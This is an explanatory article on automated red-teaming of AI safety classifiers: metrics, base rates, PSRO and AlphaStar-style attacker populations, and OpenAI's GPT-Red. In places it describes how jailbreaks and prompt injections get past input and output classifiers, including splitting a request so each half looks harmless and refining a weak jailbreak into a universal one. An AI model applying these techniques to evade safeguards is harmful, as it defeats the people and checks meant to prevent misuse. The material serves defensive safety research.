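# Automated red-teaming of safety classifiers with populations of adversarial agents

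## Safety classifiers and automated attackers

A safety classifier is a model that labels a request to an AI system, the system's answer, or the whole exchange as allowed or not allowed. Developers also call it a guard or a content filter. It usually runs alongside the language model that writes the answers, and when it flags something, the system stops the answer or sends the request elsewhere. A guarded system consists of a language model and the classifiers that screen its inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is an input that gets prohibited content out of a guarded system or a model without classifiers. Automated red-teaming uses AI agents to search for jailbreaks before malicious users find them. Some researchers train populations of attacking agents to do this, but researchers disagree about how reliably these populations expose a classifier's failures.

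Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, is a typical guarded system. Anthropic's announcement, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, describes the classifiers as separate AI systems that detect potential misuse and keep the main model from responding. When they flag a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers), the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. Other guarded systems return a fixed refusal.

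Some classifiers monitor conversations without blocking them. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, had Claude assess each conversation right after responding. On Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a 1% false-positive rate. The flags feed a later review and, as Business Today reported, block nothing by themselves. The 78% measures agreement with the stronger classifier, so it does not show how much real misuse both missed.

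### What the classifier reads, and where the threshold goes

An input classifier checks the request before the model answers, and an output classifier checks the answer. An attacker can exploit this split by making the request and the answer each look harmless on its own. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two classes of attack that did this against an earlier version of Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic trains on synthetic examples from a written set of rules. They replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which assesses the request first and then checks the answer in batches as the model writes it, always in the context of the request. It can stop the answer partway through.

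Whatever it reads, the classifier produces a score, and the operator picks the threshold above which a score counts as a flag. A false negative lets a harmful exchange through, and a false positive blocks a harmless one. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives, which at scale become over-refusal. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) reports both problems in detectors that read a model's internal activations. The main detectors blocked most of the harmless requests that shared a topic with harmful ones. Alternatives blocked fewer of those but missed many harmful requests.

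The trade is harsher than the error rates suggest, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. Out of 100,000 requests:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 500 | about 99,400 | 99,900 |

Only 95 of roughly 595 flags are correct, or about 16%. Cutting the false-flag rate to 0.05% would raise that to about 66% if the classifier still caught 95% of the harmful requests. Changing the threshold alone would not normally achieve this. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) does the same calculation for another detection problem. If 1 in 1,000 interactions is an attack, a defence that stops 90% of attacks and passes 99.9% of benign cases is right in 47.4% of its interventions.

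Operators therefore tend to set a limit on false flags first, then see how much detection they can achieve within it. Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds so that a classifier refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. In a month's trial on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, their final system flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for the first Constitutional Classifiers.

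Fable 5's filters are relatively strict. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that in the model's first days, the question "What is protein?" was diverted to the weaker model, though it soon got a normal answer. The filters are this cautious because Fable 5 without its safeguards has the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had declined to release to the general public. They also affect ordinary science questions. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 scores 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, but 55.56% if refusals count as failures.

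### Passing the classifier is half of an attack

Against a guarded system, an attacker needs the request and the answer to escape the classifier, and also needs the model to produce something harmful and useful. For a single attempt:

P(success) = P(no flag) × P(useful harmful answer, given no flag)

The second factor has to be conditional because the two barriers do not fail independently. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) wrote each of 647 harmful requests in three versions that kept the intent but differed in how openly they stated it, then gave them separately to an unguarded model, Gemma-4-31B, and to four text classifiers. Karne counted a request as leaking only if the classifier missed it and the model answered it. With every classifier set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the classifiers did worst where the model was most willing to answer.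 On the least explicit versions, of which the model answered 340, the classifiers caught between 4% and 55% of the requests that it answered and between 26% and 63% of those that it refused. A developer who reports only the overall catch rate is therefore counting many requests that the model would have refused anyway.

An attack can also get past the classifier but produce poor answers, because disguising a request or its answer takes some of the model's effort. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on Claude Opus 4 with harmless science questions. The model's accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack's formatting and to 32.3% under another's. This gap is worrying because it suggests that someone who keeps looking may find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

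Refusals in a guarded system can come from the classifier or from the model it protects. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated the two sources in systems built from one text classifier and two open-weight models. A block replaces the model's answer with a fixed message, so no prompt can count as both a block and the model's own refusal. When the classifier read disguised attacks as an attacker would send them, it blocked 28 to 30 of every 100 and the models refused another 34 to 44, so the classifier accounted for 41–45% of the refusals. Its share was zero when the harmful text arrived through a channel it does not read, and 99% when the evaluators gave it the plain request behind the disguise, which no deployed classifier would have. Total refusals alone would not show these differences, so a result is hard to interpret without knowing whether the target was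 a classifier alone, a guarded system or an unguarded model.

### Counting successes

Red-teaming means taking the attacker's role to find a system's weaknesses, and *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) distinguishes it from traditional evaluation. An ordinary evaluation yields an average over a fixed set of test cases. The 95% catch rate in the example above is one such average, and it gives little assurance against an attacker who will spend a week looking for the other 5%. Early red-teaming of language models relied on people. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, released 38,961 attacks that human testers had made on language models of three sizes.

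The usual measure is the attack success rate, and two different quantities go by that name. One is the share of attempts that succeed. The other is the share of goals (prohibited requests that the attacker wants answered) reached at least once within a stated number of attempts. If each attempt at a goal succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

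1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 1% and k at 100, that comes to 63%. A system that stops 99% of attempts can fail to protect against most of an attacker's goals if the attacker keeps trying. But the same 1% average might come from one goal in a hundred where every attempt succeeds and ninety-nine where none does, and then a hundred attempts at each would still achieve only 1% of the goals. Converting between the per-attempt and per-goal rates therefore requires knowing how the successes are spread across goals. Karne's figures for the model are per-goal, with a small budget. A request counts as answered if at least one of eight sampled responses complied, which happened for 60 of the 647 requests as originally written.

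Both quantities depend on the judge, meaning the model, rule or person that decides whether an attack succeeded. A lenient judge counts any reply other than a refusal as a success. Cunningham and colleagues used a stricter one, in which language models write a list of criteria for each question and check the answer against it. An answer counts as harmful if it meets at least half as many criteria as the answer from a model without safeguards. This standard excludes attacks that get a reply with no substance, but it also makes the result depend on how a model interprets technical detail. Anthropic recommended in November 2026 that developers check AI judges against human experts, according to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

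### The basic loop

In the simplest form of automated red-teaming, an attacker model writes an input, the target answers it, a judge scores the result, the score updates the attacker, and the loop repeats. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) described this loop early, in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, and tried several ways of updating the attacker. Their target was an unguarded chatbot built on DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher, and another copy of Gopher wrote the questions. The judge was a smaller classifier that they had trained to recognise offensive replies, and they used it only to score the chatbot's replies, not to filter them.

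With no updating at all, the attacker wrote half a million questions and 3.7% of them drew an offensive reply, which still made 18,444 failures. The researchers then put successful questions back into the attacker's prompt as examples, or trained the attacker on them. Both raised the success rate, and training cost some variety. Reinforcement learning went furthest. Here the attacker's reward rose with the judge's confidence that the reply was offensive, and a penalty held the attacker near its starting distribution of text. The training loss was a weighted sum,

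loss = (1 − α) × reinforcement-learning loss + α × distance from the starting model

where a smaller α leaves the attacker freer to chase the reward. At α = 0.3 it drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, and 78% of its questions contained the same word. This is mode collapse, an attacker's convergence on a few strategies that already work. At α = 0.4 its questions were about as difficult and as varied as those of paid human adversaries.

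For a developer who wants a supply of failures to train on, an attacker that succeeds more than 40% of the time may be ten times better than one that succeeds 3.7% of the time. But it could well give a worse survey of the chatbot's weaknesses. Coverage, the share of a system's real weaknesses that a search finds, does not improve when an attacker hits the same weakness thousands of times. None of the methods that Perez and colleagues compared, including human adversaries, beat all the others on both difficulty and variety.

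They also acknowledged that a judge that misses harmful replies prevents the loop from detecting whole kinds of failure. Lowering the judge's threshold recovers some of them but causes more false alarms. They proposed the method as a complement to manual testing and did not claim that it would find every serious oversight.

The loop is the same against a guarded system, except that the target includes the classifier, so the score has to reflect whether an attack gets past both the classifier and the model. An attacker rewarded just for avoiding a flag may learn to write harmless requests. If it is rewarded only for getting a full harmful answer, it may go a very long time without a reward and so have nothing to learn from.

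### One attacker or many

The vocabulary for running many attackers comes from league training, a method in which game-playing agents train against a growing roster of other agents. The main policy is the agent that the developers want to strengthen, here the classifier or guarded system under attack. An exploiter is an agent trained only to find and use other agents' weaknesses. A population is several separately trained agents kept at the same time in the same role, such as ten attackers trained from different starting points or with different rewards. The opponent pool is the set of opponents that an agent meets during training or testing, and it is fixed if no new opponents are added.

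Researchers hold three main views on how to find a classifier's failures. Some favour a population of attackers, each trained to beat the current defence, because they expect it to find kinds of weakness that a single attacker would stop exploring once one attack worked. Others expect better results from a single capable, general-purpose agent that plans an attack, tries it and revises it based on the result. A third group argues that skilled people with enough time and incentive still find failures that automated attackers miss, so a defence tested only by machines remains unproven.

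Many researchers hold more than one of these views, and the large developers combine methods. OpenAI pairs automated tests with expert review, and Google pairs them with human red-teaming, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A Chinese press report, 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), covers Anvil, a single automated attacker that Anthropic built based on Claude. Anthropic also gives human testers access to its guarded systems. A single team can combine methods too. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how US and British government testers built software that refines attacks step by step, and used it to turn a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, a single strategy that works across most prohibited requests in a domain.

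## How a population of attackers is trained

Researchers developed the reasoning behind attacker populations for poker and video games before applying it to language models. Populations are meant to keep training from going in circles. Suppose a developer retrains a classifier to stop attack A, the new version is vulnerable to attack B, and the fix for B makes it vulnerable to A again. The developer can keep retraining indefinitely without making progress, even though every version beats the attack that came just before it. Game theorists call games with this structure, such as rock-paper-scissors, non-transitive. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the main training method, points out that these games have no clear ranking from worse strategies to better ones, so a learner has to keep a population of strategies.

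### Attack success as a payoff matrix

Running every saved attacker (A1, A2 and so on) against every saved defender (D1, D2 and so on) produces a table of attack success rates called the payoff matrix. A defender is a classifier or a guarded system, and the entry u(a, d) is the success rate of attacker a against defender d. If the attacker's only objective is to raise this rate and the defender's only objective is to lower it, the game is zero-sum, because one side gains exactly what the other loses.

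A developer can also pick a defender at random for each request. If y1, y2 and so on are the probabilities of picking each one, an attacker's success rate against the mixture y is

u(a, y) = y1 × u(a, D1) + y2 × u(a, D2) + …

The best response to y is the attacker with the highest such rate:

BR(y) = argmax of u(a, y), over all possible attackers a

The maximum is over all possible attackers, and the pool contains only a few of them. An equilibrium mixture, by contrast, can refer to the pool alone. It is a mixture x* of attackers and a mixture y* of defenders from which neither side gains by switching:

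u(Ai, y*) ≤ u(x*, y*) ≤ u(x*, Dj), for every Ai and Dj in the pool

The middle term is the value of the game played within the pool, and a computer finds it quickly for tables of this size. Exploitability is the amount by which that value understates what a new attacker could achieve:

exploitability = (max of u(a, y*) over all possible attackers) − (max of u(Ai, y*) over attackers in the pool)

Game theorists usually add the other player's corresponding gap to the attacker's, and Bighashdel and colleagues define this sum for any number of players. A developer who wants to know what a classifier misses needs only the attacker's gap.

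Here is a small example with two attackers and two defenders in the pool, and a third attacker that nobody has trained yet:

| | D1 | D2 | Even mix of D1 and D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| A2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| A3 (not in the pool) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The even mix is the defenders' equilibrium because it holds both known attackers to 0.35, and any other mix would give one of them more. But A3 gets 0.5 against it, so testing with only the known attackers understates the mix's weakness by 0.15. A developer who looked for the strongest attack on each classifier separately would miss A3, because A1 does better against D1 and A2 does better against D2. The developer would find it only by training an attacker against the mix.

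The 0.35 also assumes that the developer actually mixes. A developer that deploys D1 alone faces an attack success rate of 0.6, because A1 always meets the classifier it is good against. Mixing helps less than it seems to if the attacker can retry. With a fresh random draw each time, A1's chance of at least one success rises from 35% in one attempt to about 58% in two independent attempts.

### Policy-space response oracles

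Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, turned this reasoning into a general training procedure, policy-space response oracles (PSRO). An oracle here is whatever method produces a best response, exact or approximate. Applied to attackers and classifiers, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Start with a few attackers and defenders, run them all against each other, and fill in the payoff matrix.
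2. Solve the matrix for a mixture of attackers and a mixture of defenders.
3. Train a new attacker against defenders drawn from the defenders' mixture, and a new defender against attackers drawn from the attackers' mixture.
4. Add both to the pool, run the missing match-ups, and go back to step 2.

The existing opponents stay frozen during step 3. If both sides learned at once, each would train against an opponent that kept changing, and many learning algorithms would lose their guarantees. With the opponents frozen, training the new attacker is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. It follows the basic loop of attacking, judging and updating, except that each attempt may target a different opponent.

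In the example, the first round adds A3. Now no mix of D1 and D2 can hold the attackers below 0.5, and the attackers' equilibrium is to use A3 every time. Suppose the next round trains a defender, D3, that does better against A3:

| | D1 | D2 | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| A2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| A3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The defenders' equilibrium is now 20% D1, 20% D2 and 60% D3, and the value falls to 0.38. D3 is useful only because of A3. In the first round it would have conceded 0.4 to attackers that the even mix held to 0.35. D3 is also the best choice for a firm that can deploy just one classifier, since no attacker in the pool gets more than 0.4 against it, whereas D1 and D2 each concede 0.6 to at least one attacker. But the 0.38 applies only to these three attackers, and a fourth could raise it again.

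The mixture chosen in step 2 determines the training algorithm. Training each new agent against only the latest opponent is iterated best response, which cycles forever in rock-paper-scissors. Training against all past opponents equally often is fictitious play. Training against the equilibrium mixture is the double oracle algorithm, which McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2003 for planning problems.

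Training against the equilibrium mixture can leave out opponents that still matter. Once A3 joined the pool, the attackers' equilibrium gave A1 and A2 no weight, so D3 could have trained without meeting either and ended up doing badly against both. Lanctot and colleagues therefore guaranteed every saved policy a minimum share of the games, γ divided by the number of policies. In their poker experiments, γ = 0.4 worked best for lowering exploitability. With three attackers, that value would give each at least 13% of the games.

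"A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning" gives its clearest evidence for training against a population in laser tag, a two-player grid-world game. Pairs of agents trained together in several runs that differed only in their random seeds, and agents from different runs then played each other. Agents lost 34.2% of their reward with these new partners on the smallest map and 71.7% on the largest, because they had learned to deal with one particular partner. A parallel version of PSRO with ten levels of opponents cut the losses to 5.5% and 15.0%. An attacker and a classifier that train only against each other may also adapt too narrowly, in which case a falling attack success rate is weak evidence that the classifier can resist other attackers.

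Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023) brought this family of methods to red-teaming in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*. Their targets were language models without separate classifiers, and they claimed convergence to an approximate equilibrium.

### What convergence requires

According to Bighashdel and colleagues, PSRO with equilibrium mixtures reaches an equilibrium of the full game if the game is finite, the training step always has a non-zero chance of finding a better strategy when one exists, and there are enough rounds. Exploitability is then zero, even against strategies that were not in the starting population.

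If prompts have a limited length and a fixed vocabulary, the number of possible prompts is finite but very large. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10^50 prompts of ten tokens. In the worst case, the pool has to grow until it contains every strategy in the game. This happens even in rock-paper-scissors, whose equilibrium needs all three moves. Bighashdel and colleagues also cite a proof that the double oracle algorithm can take exponentially many rounds in games with hidden information. When every round requires training language models, a developer can't run enough rounds to guarantee an equilibrium.

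The condition on finding better strategies is more likely to fail outright. A language model gives some probability to almost any string, but an attack that it would write once in 10^30 samples will never earn a reward, so the model can't learn from it. Training methods also discourage large departures from the starting model. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), which trains both an attacker and a defender model, penalises them, as Perez and colleagues did. This training aims for a true best response only if the penalty has no weight, and lowering the weight makes mode collapse more likely.

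An approximate best response therefore gives only a lower bound on exploitability. Suppose training in the example produces an attacker that gets 0.42 against the even mix of D1 and D2. The developer measures a gap of 0.07, although the true gap is at least 0.15. If the new attacker gets 0.33, the developer measures no gap and may well stop. Bighashdel and colleagues report that this stopping point is called a resource-bounded equilibrium and is interpreted as "with these resources, we did not refute that this is an NE" (a Nash equilibrium). The same interpretation fits most claims that a classifier has survived automated red-teaming.

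The rates in the matrix are estimates from repeated runs. With 100 attempts per cell, the estimate of a true rate of 0.35 has a standard error of almost 0.05. Exploitability also does not always fall from one round to the next. In some games it rises until the last round, when the algorithm finds the equilibrium. A developer who stops early may therefore have a worse mixture than the previous round's, and cannot tell this from the pool's figures.

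These problems appear even in small games. Lanctot and colleagues tested PSRO on Leduc poker, which uses a six-card deck and is small enough for a computer to work out exact best responses. Exploitability fell quickly at first, then levelled off above zero. A rival method based on fictitious play reached lower exploitability, but PSRO's agents won more against weak fixed opponents. The researchers suggested that PSRO may trade some precision for an ability to adapt to different opponents. A method that levels off in a game this small seems unlikely to converge on the space of all prompts.

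Two papers prove results about the equilibrium for language models that learn to answer safely themselves, without a separate classifier. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) shows that a defender at equilibrium gives a safe response to every prompt. If one prompt still drew an unsafe response, the attacker would always send that prompt, and the defender could then do better by changing its policy, so the two would not be at equilibrium. *MAGIC* (2026) reaches a similar result by treating the game as sequential, since the defender sees the prompt before it answers. It requires the defender to respond optimally to every possible prompt, including those that the current attacker never sends. Neither result gives a way to tell how far a training run is from equilibrium.

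*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) proves that its game has a unique equilibrium when policies are tabular, meaning that the response to each prompt is a separate entry that training can change without affecting the others. A neural network has no such separate entries, so training a classifier to stop one attack also changes its scores on other requests and can make an earlier attack work again.

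### AlphaStar's league

The best-known training population played the video game StarCraft II. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the resulting agent, AlphaStar, which was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. The training method, called league training, is related to PSRO. It divides the agents into types and gives each type its own rule for choosing opponents, whereas PSRO solves for one mixture and trains every agent against it.

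All the agents began as copies of networks that had learned to imitate human play. As they trained, the system added frozen copies of them, called players, to the league. After 44 days the league contained almost 900 players.

| Type | Number | Opponents | When a frozen copy joins | Reset to the starting network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agents | 3 | 35% self-play, 50% all past players, 15% past exploiters and old players that the agent can no longer beat | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
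| Main exploiters | 3 | Main agents, including older versions when the current ones are too strong | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Every time |
| League exploiters | 6 | All past players | After beating every player in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | 25% of the time |

A main exploiter only has to beat the league's main agents, even if every other agent can beat it. DeepMind (2019), which built AlphaStar, compared exploiters to friends who practise with a player to expose the player's flaws. League exploiters look for strategies that no agent in the league can beat. For a safety classifier, a main exploiter would attack the current version, and a league exploiter would look for attacks that get past every version so far.

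The league resets exploiters because training gives an agent with one winning trick little incentive to find another. Returning the agent to the starting network makes it search again, this time against a main agent that has had a chance to learn from the first trick. These resets are the league's main protection against mode collapse among exploiters.

Playing all past players equally often would waste most games on opponents that the agent already beats. The league therefore samples harder opponents more often. When agent A trains against a set of frozen players, the probability of meeting player B is

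P(B) = f(chance that A beats B) ÷ sum of f(chance that A beats C) over all players C in the set

The default weighting is f(x) = (1 − x)^p, where a larger p concentrates training on the hardest opponents. For main exploiters and struggling main agents, the researchers used f(x) = x(1 − x) instead, which favours opponents of about the agent's own strength. A beginner learns little from losing every game. For three opponents and p = 2, the rules work out as follows:

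| Chance of beating the opponent | Equal sampling | (1 − x)^2 | x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 33% | 71% | 32% |

An exploit may be a single player among hundreds, so under equal sampling the main agent could ignore it and still win most of its games. The weighted rule discourages this by selecting opponents more often when they tend to beat the main agent. If the rule were copied directly to classifiers, though, a classifier would get almost no training against an attack it stops 99% of the time, even though that attack may well work for someone who keeps retrying. It would probably be better to calculate x from the attack's chance of succeeding at least once in a realistic number of attempts.

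### What the exploiters added

Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of the league separately in a simplified setting, with one map, one of the game's three races on both sides, and shorter training. They measured the main agents' Elo, a rating in which a higher number predicts more wins. They also calculated relative population performance, the expected result when two leagues play each other and each uses its equilibrium mixture of agents.

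| League | Elo of main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

Both types of exploiter helped by similar amounts. The second measure rose much more sharply than the first, as one would expect if exploiters mostly close off weaknesses that an average opponent never finds. The researchers describe this second measure as a measure of exploitability, but like the 0.35 in the worked example, it covers only the strategies in the leagues being compared.

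The researchers also compared different choices of opponents, without any exploiters. Pure self-play reached an Elo of 1,519, almost as high as the 1,540 of the mix that the league used. But its agents had forgotten how to beat some of their predecessors, a problem that a developer would probably miss by looking only at average strength. Each agent's lowest win rate against its own past versions, averaged over training, was 46% for self-play and 71% for the mix. Fictitious play scored 69% on this measure but reached an Elo of only 1,143.

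In the final league, Vinyals and colleagues counted cycles of three players in which each beats the next at least 70% of the time, as in rock-paper-scissors. Around 3,000,000 of these cycles involved at least one exploiter, and only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. Exploiters made up nine of the twelve agents in training, which explains some of the difference but hardly a factor of 15,000. The main agents had mostly stopped cycling, while the exploiters kept finding specialised strategies that beat some players and lost to others.

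The main exploiters did worse and worse during training. This could mean either that the main agents had fewer weaknesses or that the exploiters had become worse at finding them. As a partial check, the researchers tested the main agents against a separate set of 17 strategies that they had chosen by hand and trained without exploiters. The main agents improved against those too, which supports the first explanation. Any team that trains attackers against a classifier needs a check of this kind, because a fall in the attackers' success is the result the team hopes to see.

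It is uncertain how much of this carries over to a different setting, partly because the league depended heavily on human examples. With no human data, AlphaStar's Elo in the simplified setting was 149. Starting from the imitation network raised it to 1,020, and adding a penalty for moving away from that network raised it to 1,400. This kind of penalty makes a best response only approximate, but it also made the search work. Vinyals and colleagues explain that random exploration will not find some good strategies because they require thousands of correct steps before they bring any benefit. An attacker built on a language model has an advantage here because it begins with what people have written, though it may also overlook what they overlooked.

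Scale also matters. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an attempt to reproduce the league with a small fraction of DeepMind's computing power, using one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. Training kept improving the agents, but the league's strength and variety remained significantly limited. AlphaStar's exploiters were also not especially effective. Huang, Wu and colleagues, in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, gave exploiters specific goals and found that they were much better at spotting weaknesses than exploiters without goals. Adding more attackers of the same kind may therefore help less than telling each one what to look for.

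AlphaStar's rating against human players also does not directly measure how far people could exploit it in repeated play, as Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge. It played under anonymous accounts, so its opponents could not study it over many games. Someone attacking a deployed classifier, however, can usually send it many requests and learn from each result.

### Where the comparison with games strains

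StarCraft has exact rules, so the game software can always determine who won, but red-teaming relies on a fallible judge. An attacker trained on the judge's verdicts learns to exploit the judge's mistakes as well as the defender's. Suppose A3's rate of 0.5 in the first example consists of 0.3 real successes and 0.2 harmless answers that the judge wrongly counted as successes. A3 is then a weaker attacker than either A1 or A2 against the even mix, and most of the effort of defending against it is wasted. PSRO makes this problem worse over time because it searches for the highest-scoring attacker in every round, and errors in an attacker's favour raise its score.

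Any way of winning a game counts, but an attack on a classifier must also complete its assigned task. Developers can enforce this by rewarding the attacker only for successful attacks that do so, as *Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026) does. The game is then no longer zero-sum, because an attack that fails at its task but draws some other harmful answer is a loss for the defender and earns the attacker nothing. Outside zero-sum games, different equilibria can have different values, finding one is computationally much harder, and training may settle on one and leave the others unexplored.

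The defender also has to serve harmless users. A classifier that blocks everything would have a zero in every cell of the payoff matrix and would win any game scored on attack success alone. The simplest remedy is to add a cost for over-refusal to each defender's column:

defender's cost = attack success rate + λ × over-refusal rate

If over-refusal depends only on which defender is running, penalizing it doesn't change the attacker's incentives, and the methods for zero-sum games still work on the adjusted matrix. Choosing λ is difficult. Suppose that D1 and D2 never block a harmless request. At λ = 0.4, the even mix has a loss of 0.35 and blocking everything has a loss of 0.4, so the developer keeps the mix. At λ = 0.3, the loss from blocking everything falls to 0.3, and the equilibrium is to block everything. Unlike in StarCraft, where the rules define winning, the developer has to decide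 how many refusals of harmless requests are as bad as one successful attack, or set a fixed limit on false flags and train within it.

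## The case for trained populations

Supporters of trained populations argue that a fixed attack set soon stops improving a classifier. Once the classifier has learned to block the known jailbreaks in the set, training on them teaches it nothing more, even if many other attacks would still work. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, argue that language models overfit in this way to the attack patterns in their training data and stay vulnerable to attackers who adapt. Pahwa and colleagues argue that guards also stop improving once they have learned their training set, while real attackers change their methods.

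The proposed remedy is to train against an opponent that keeps learning. When the defender fixes a weakness, the attacker stops earning rewards for exploiting it and has to look for another, so new failures keep appearing as long as both sides train. One adapting opponent may not be enough, because a single attacker and defender tend to settle on a single strategy and stop learning. Using several opponents that fail in different ways makes it harder for any one trick to succeed.

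This argument can support the claim that training with a population produces a better defender, and also the claim that a population finds more of the failures in a given classifier, which a developer wants to know about shortly before release. The first claim can be true without the second, because a defender may improve by practising against thousands of variations on five attacks even if the attackers missed a sixth. The published evidence is considerably better for the first claim.

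### Several attackers in a long conversation

Ma and colleagues made an early version of the argument when they objected to training an attacker against a target that never changes. In their example of such an attacker, 54.7% of its outputs were questions about stealing and 23.1% were questions about killing. They explain this through Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. By the same reasoning, such an attacker may learn to fool the scoring system with strings that no real user would type.

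The attacking side is a population of several red-team models, each meant to stand in for a human expert with a different background and style of attack. The attacking and defending models both train, and training treats red-teaming as a game with two levels. At the lower level, a model writes one sentence, and each token is a decision. At the upper level, each sentence is a move in a conversation where attacker and defender take turns. An attacker that meets a refusal can therefore try again from a different angle, which the single-question methods of the time did not allow. The method then looks for the strongest mixture of the saved models, much as PSRO does, and includes a measure of diversity in that step to counter mode collapse.

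Ma and colleagues report that the method found varied and less explicit attacks against several language models, and that training over many rounds of dialogue made the attackers more aggressive and the defenders safer. They also tested whether red-teaming is a "spinning top" game, in which strategies of middling skill beat one another in many cycles while the very best and very worst strategies form few. They report that it fits this pattern and conclude that it needs a population to escape the cycles.

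That is a reason to expect populations to help with both training and searching. But the cycles occurred among language models that reply in full sentences. A classifier returns only a score, so attackers may well have fewer ways to specialise against one version and then lose to the next.

### One attacker against many defenders

In OpenAI's GPT-Red, which the company described in July 2026, a single attacker trains against a population of defenders. The defenders are language models without separate classifiers. GPT-Red mainly uses prompt injections, which are inputs that make a model follow instructions from someone with no authority to give them. A direct injection comes in a chat message and overrides the developer's rules. An indirect injection is placed in material an agent reads while working, such as a web page, an email or a file.

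Each round of training runs as follows:

1. The system picks a task, such as a web search or a coding job, and one of the defender models.
2. It picks a place where the attacker may write, typically the text that one tool returns, and gives the attacker a goal, such as leaking simulated private data.
3. The attacker tries out drafts on the defender, sees how it reacts, and submits one final attack. The trial runs do not count.
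4. Programs and language models check that the attack keeps to the rules. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. The defender resumes its task from the point where the attack appears.
6. Graders check whether the attacker reached its goal and whether the defender finished its task, and reinforcement learning updates both models.

The rewards are typically asymmetric. The attacker earns its reward by reaching its goal within the rules, while the defender must both resist the attack and complete the user's task. A defender that abandons the task at the first suspicious line earns no reward, even though the attack failed, which discourages over-refusal without a separate penalty. Jailbreak training, a smaller part of the run, has no user task to complete. A rubric scores how close the defender's answer comes to a maximally harmful one, and the attacker is rewarded for raising that score and the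 defender for lowering it.

The validity checks stop the attacker from winning by changing things no real attacker controls, such as how the search tool works. For jailbreaks, further filters reject conversations that no plausible user would have and attacks that already contain the prohibited content and only ask the model to rework it. The graders can still be wrong. In the tests of direct injections, the attackers often exploited rules so ambiguous that the grader would count a reasonable answer as a failure.

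### What many defenders changed

In preliminary runs, Wallace and colleagues gave the attacker only one defender, and the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. Adding defenders that were each highly robust to different kinds of attack reduced this collapse. When defenders have different weaknesses, an attacker does better by probing the one it faces than by reusing the same attack.

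They checked this with an early version of GPT-Red that trained against nine frozen defenders. After training, they replayed the successful attacks on each model against the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, so the attacker had learned at least some weaknesses particular to individual models. This gives limited support to the claim about finding failures. An attacker with one universal trick would have found the same weakness in all nine models, but an attack that barely worked on its original target could also fail elsewhere by chance. The test also doesn't measure what share of any model's weaknesses the attacker found.

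A set of smaller experiments paired one attacker with a smaller GPT-5-series defender on tasks where the attacker tries to make the defender break a developer's rule. The attacker's success rate rose as it discovered a strategy and dipped when the defender learned to resist it, and the attacker then moved on to another. More complex attacks appeared only late in training. Defenders trained against an attacker that was also learning became more robust to direct injections outside the training set than defenders trained against a frozen attacker, even one that could test its drafts first. When only the attacker learned, it did well against the defender it trained with but worse against others, and it was more likely to collapse.

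These experiments support the claim about defenders, but they vary whether the opponent learns, not the number of opponents. The evidence for using many opponents comes from the preliminary runs and the transfer test.

### GPT-Red against people and against GPT-5.5

For the final version, OpenAI started from GPT-5.5 and trained it against a range of the company's models, up to and including GPT-5.5. The run took roughly as much computing power as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a recent production model.

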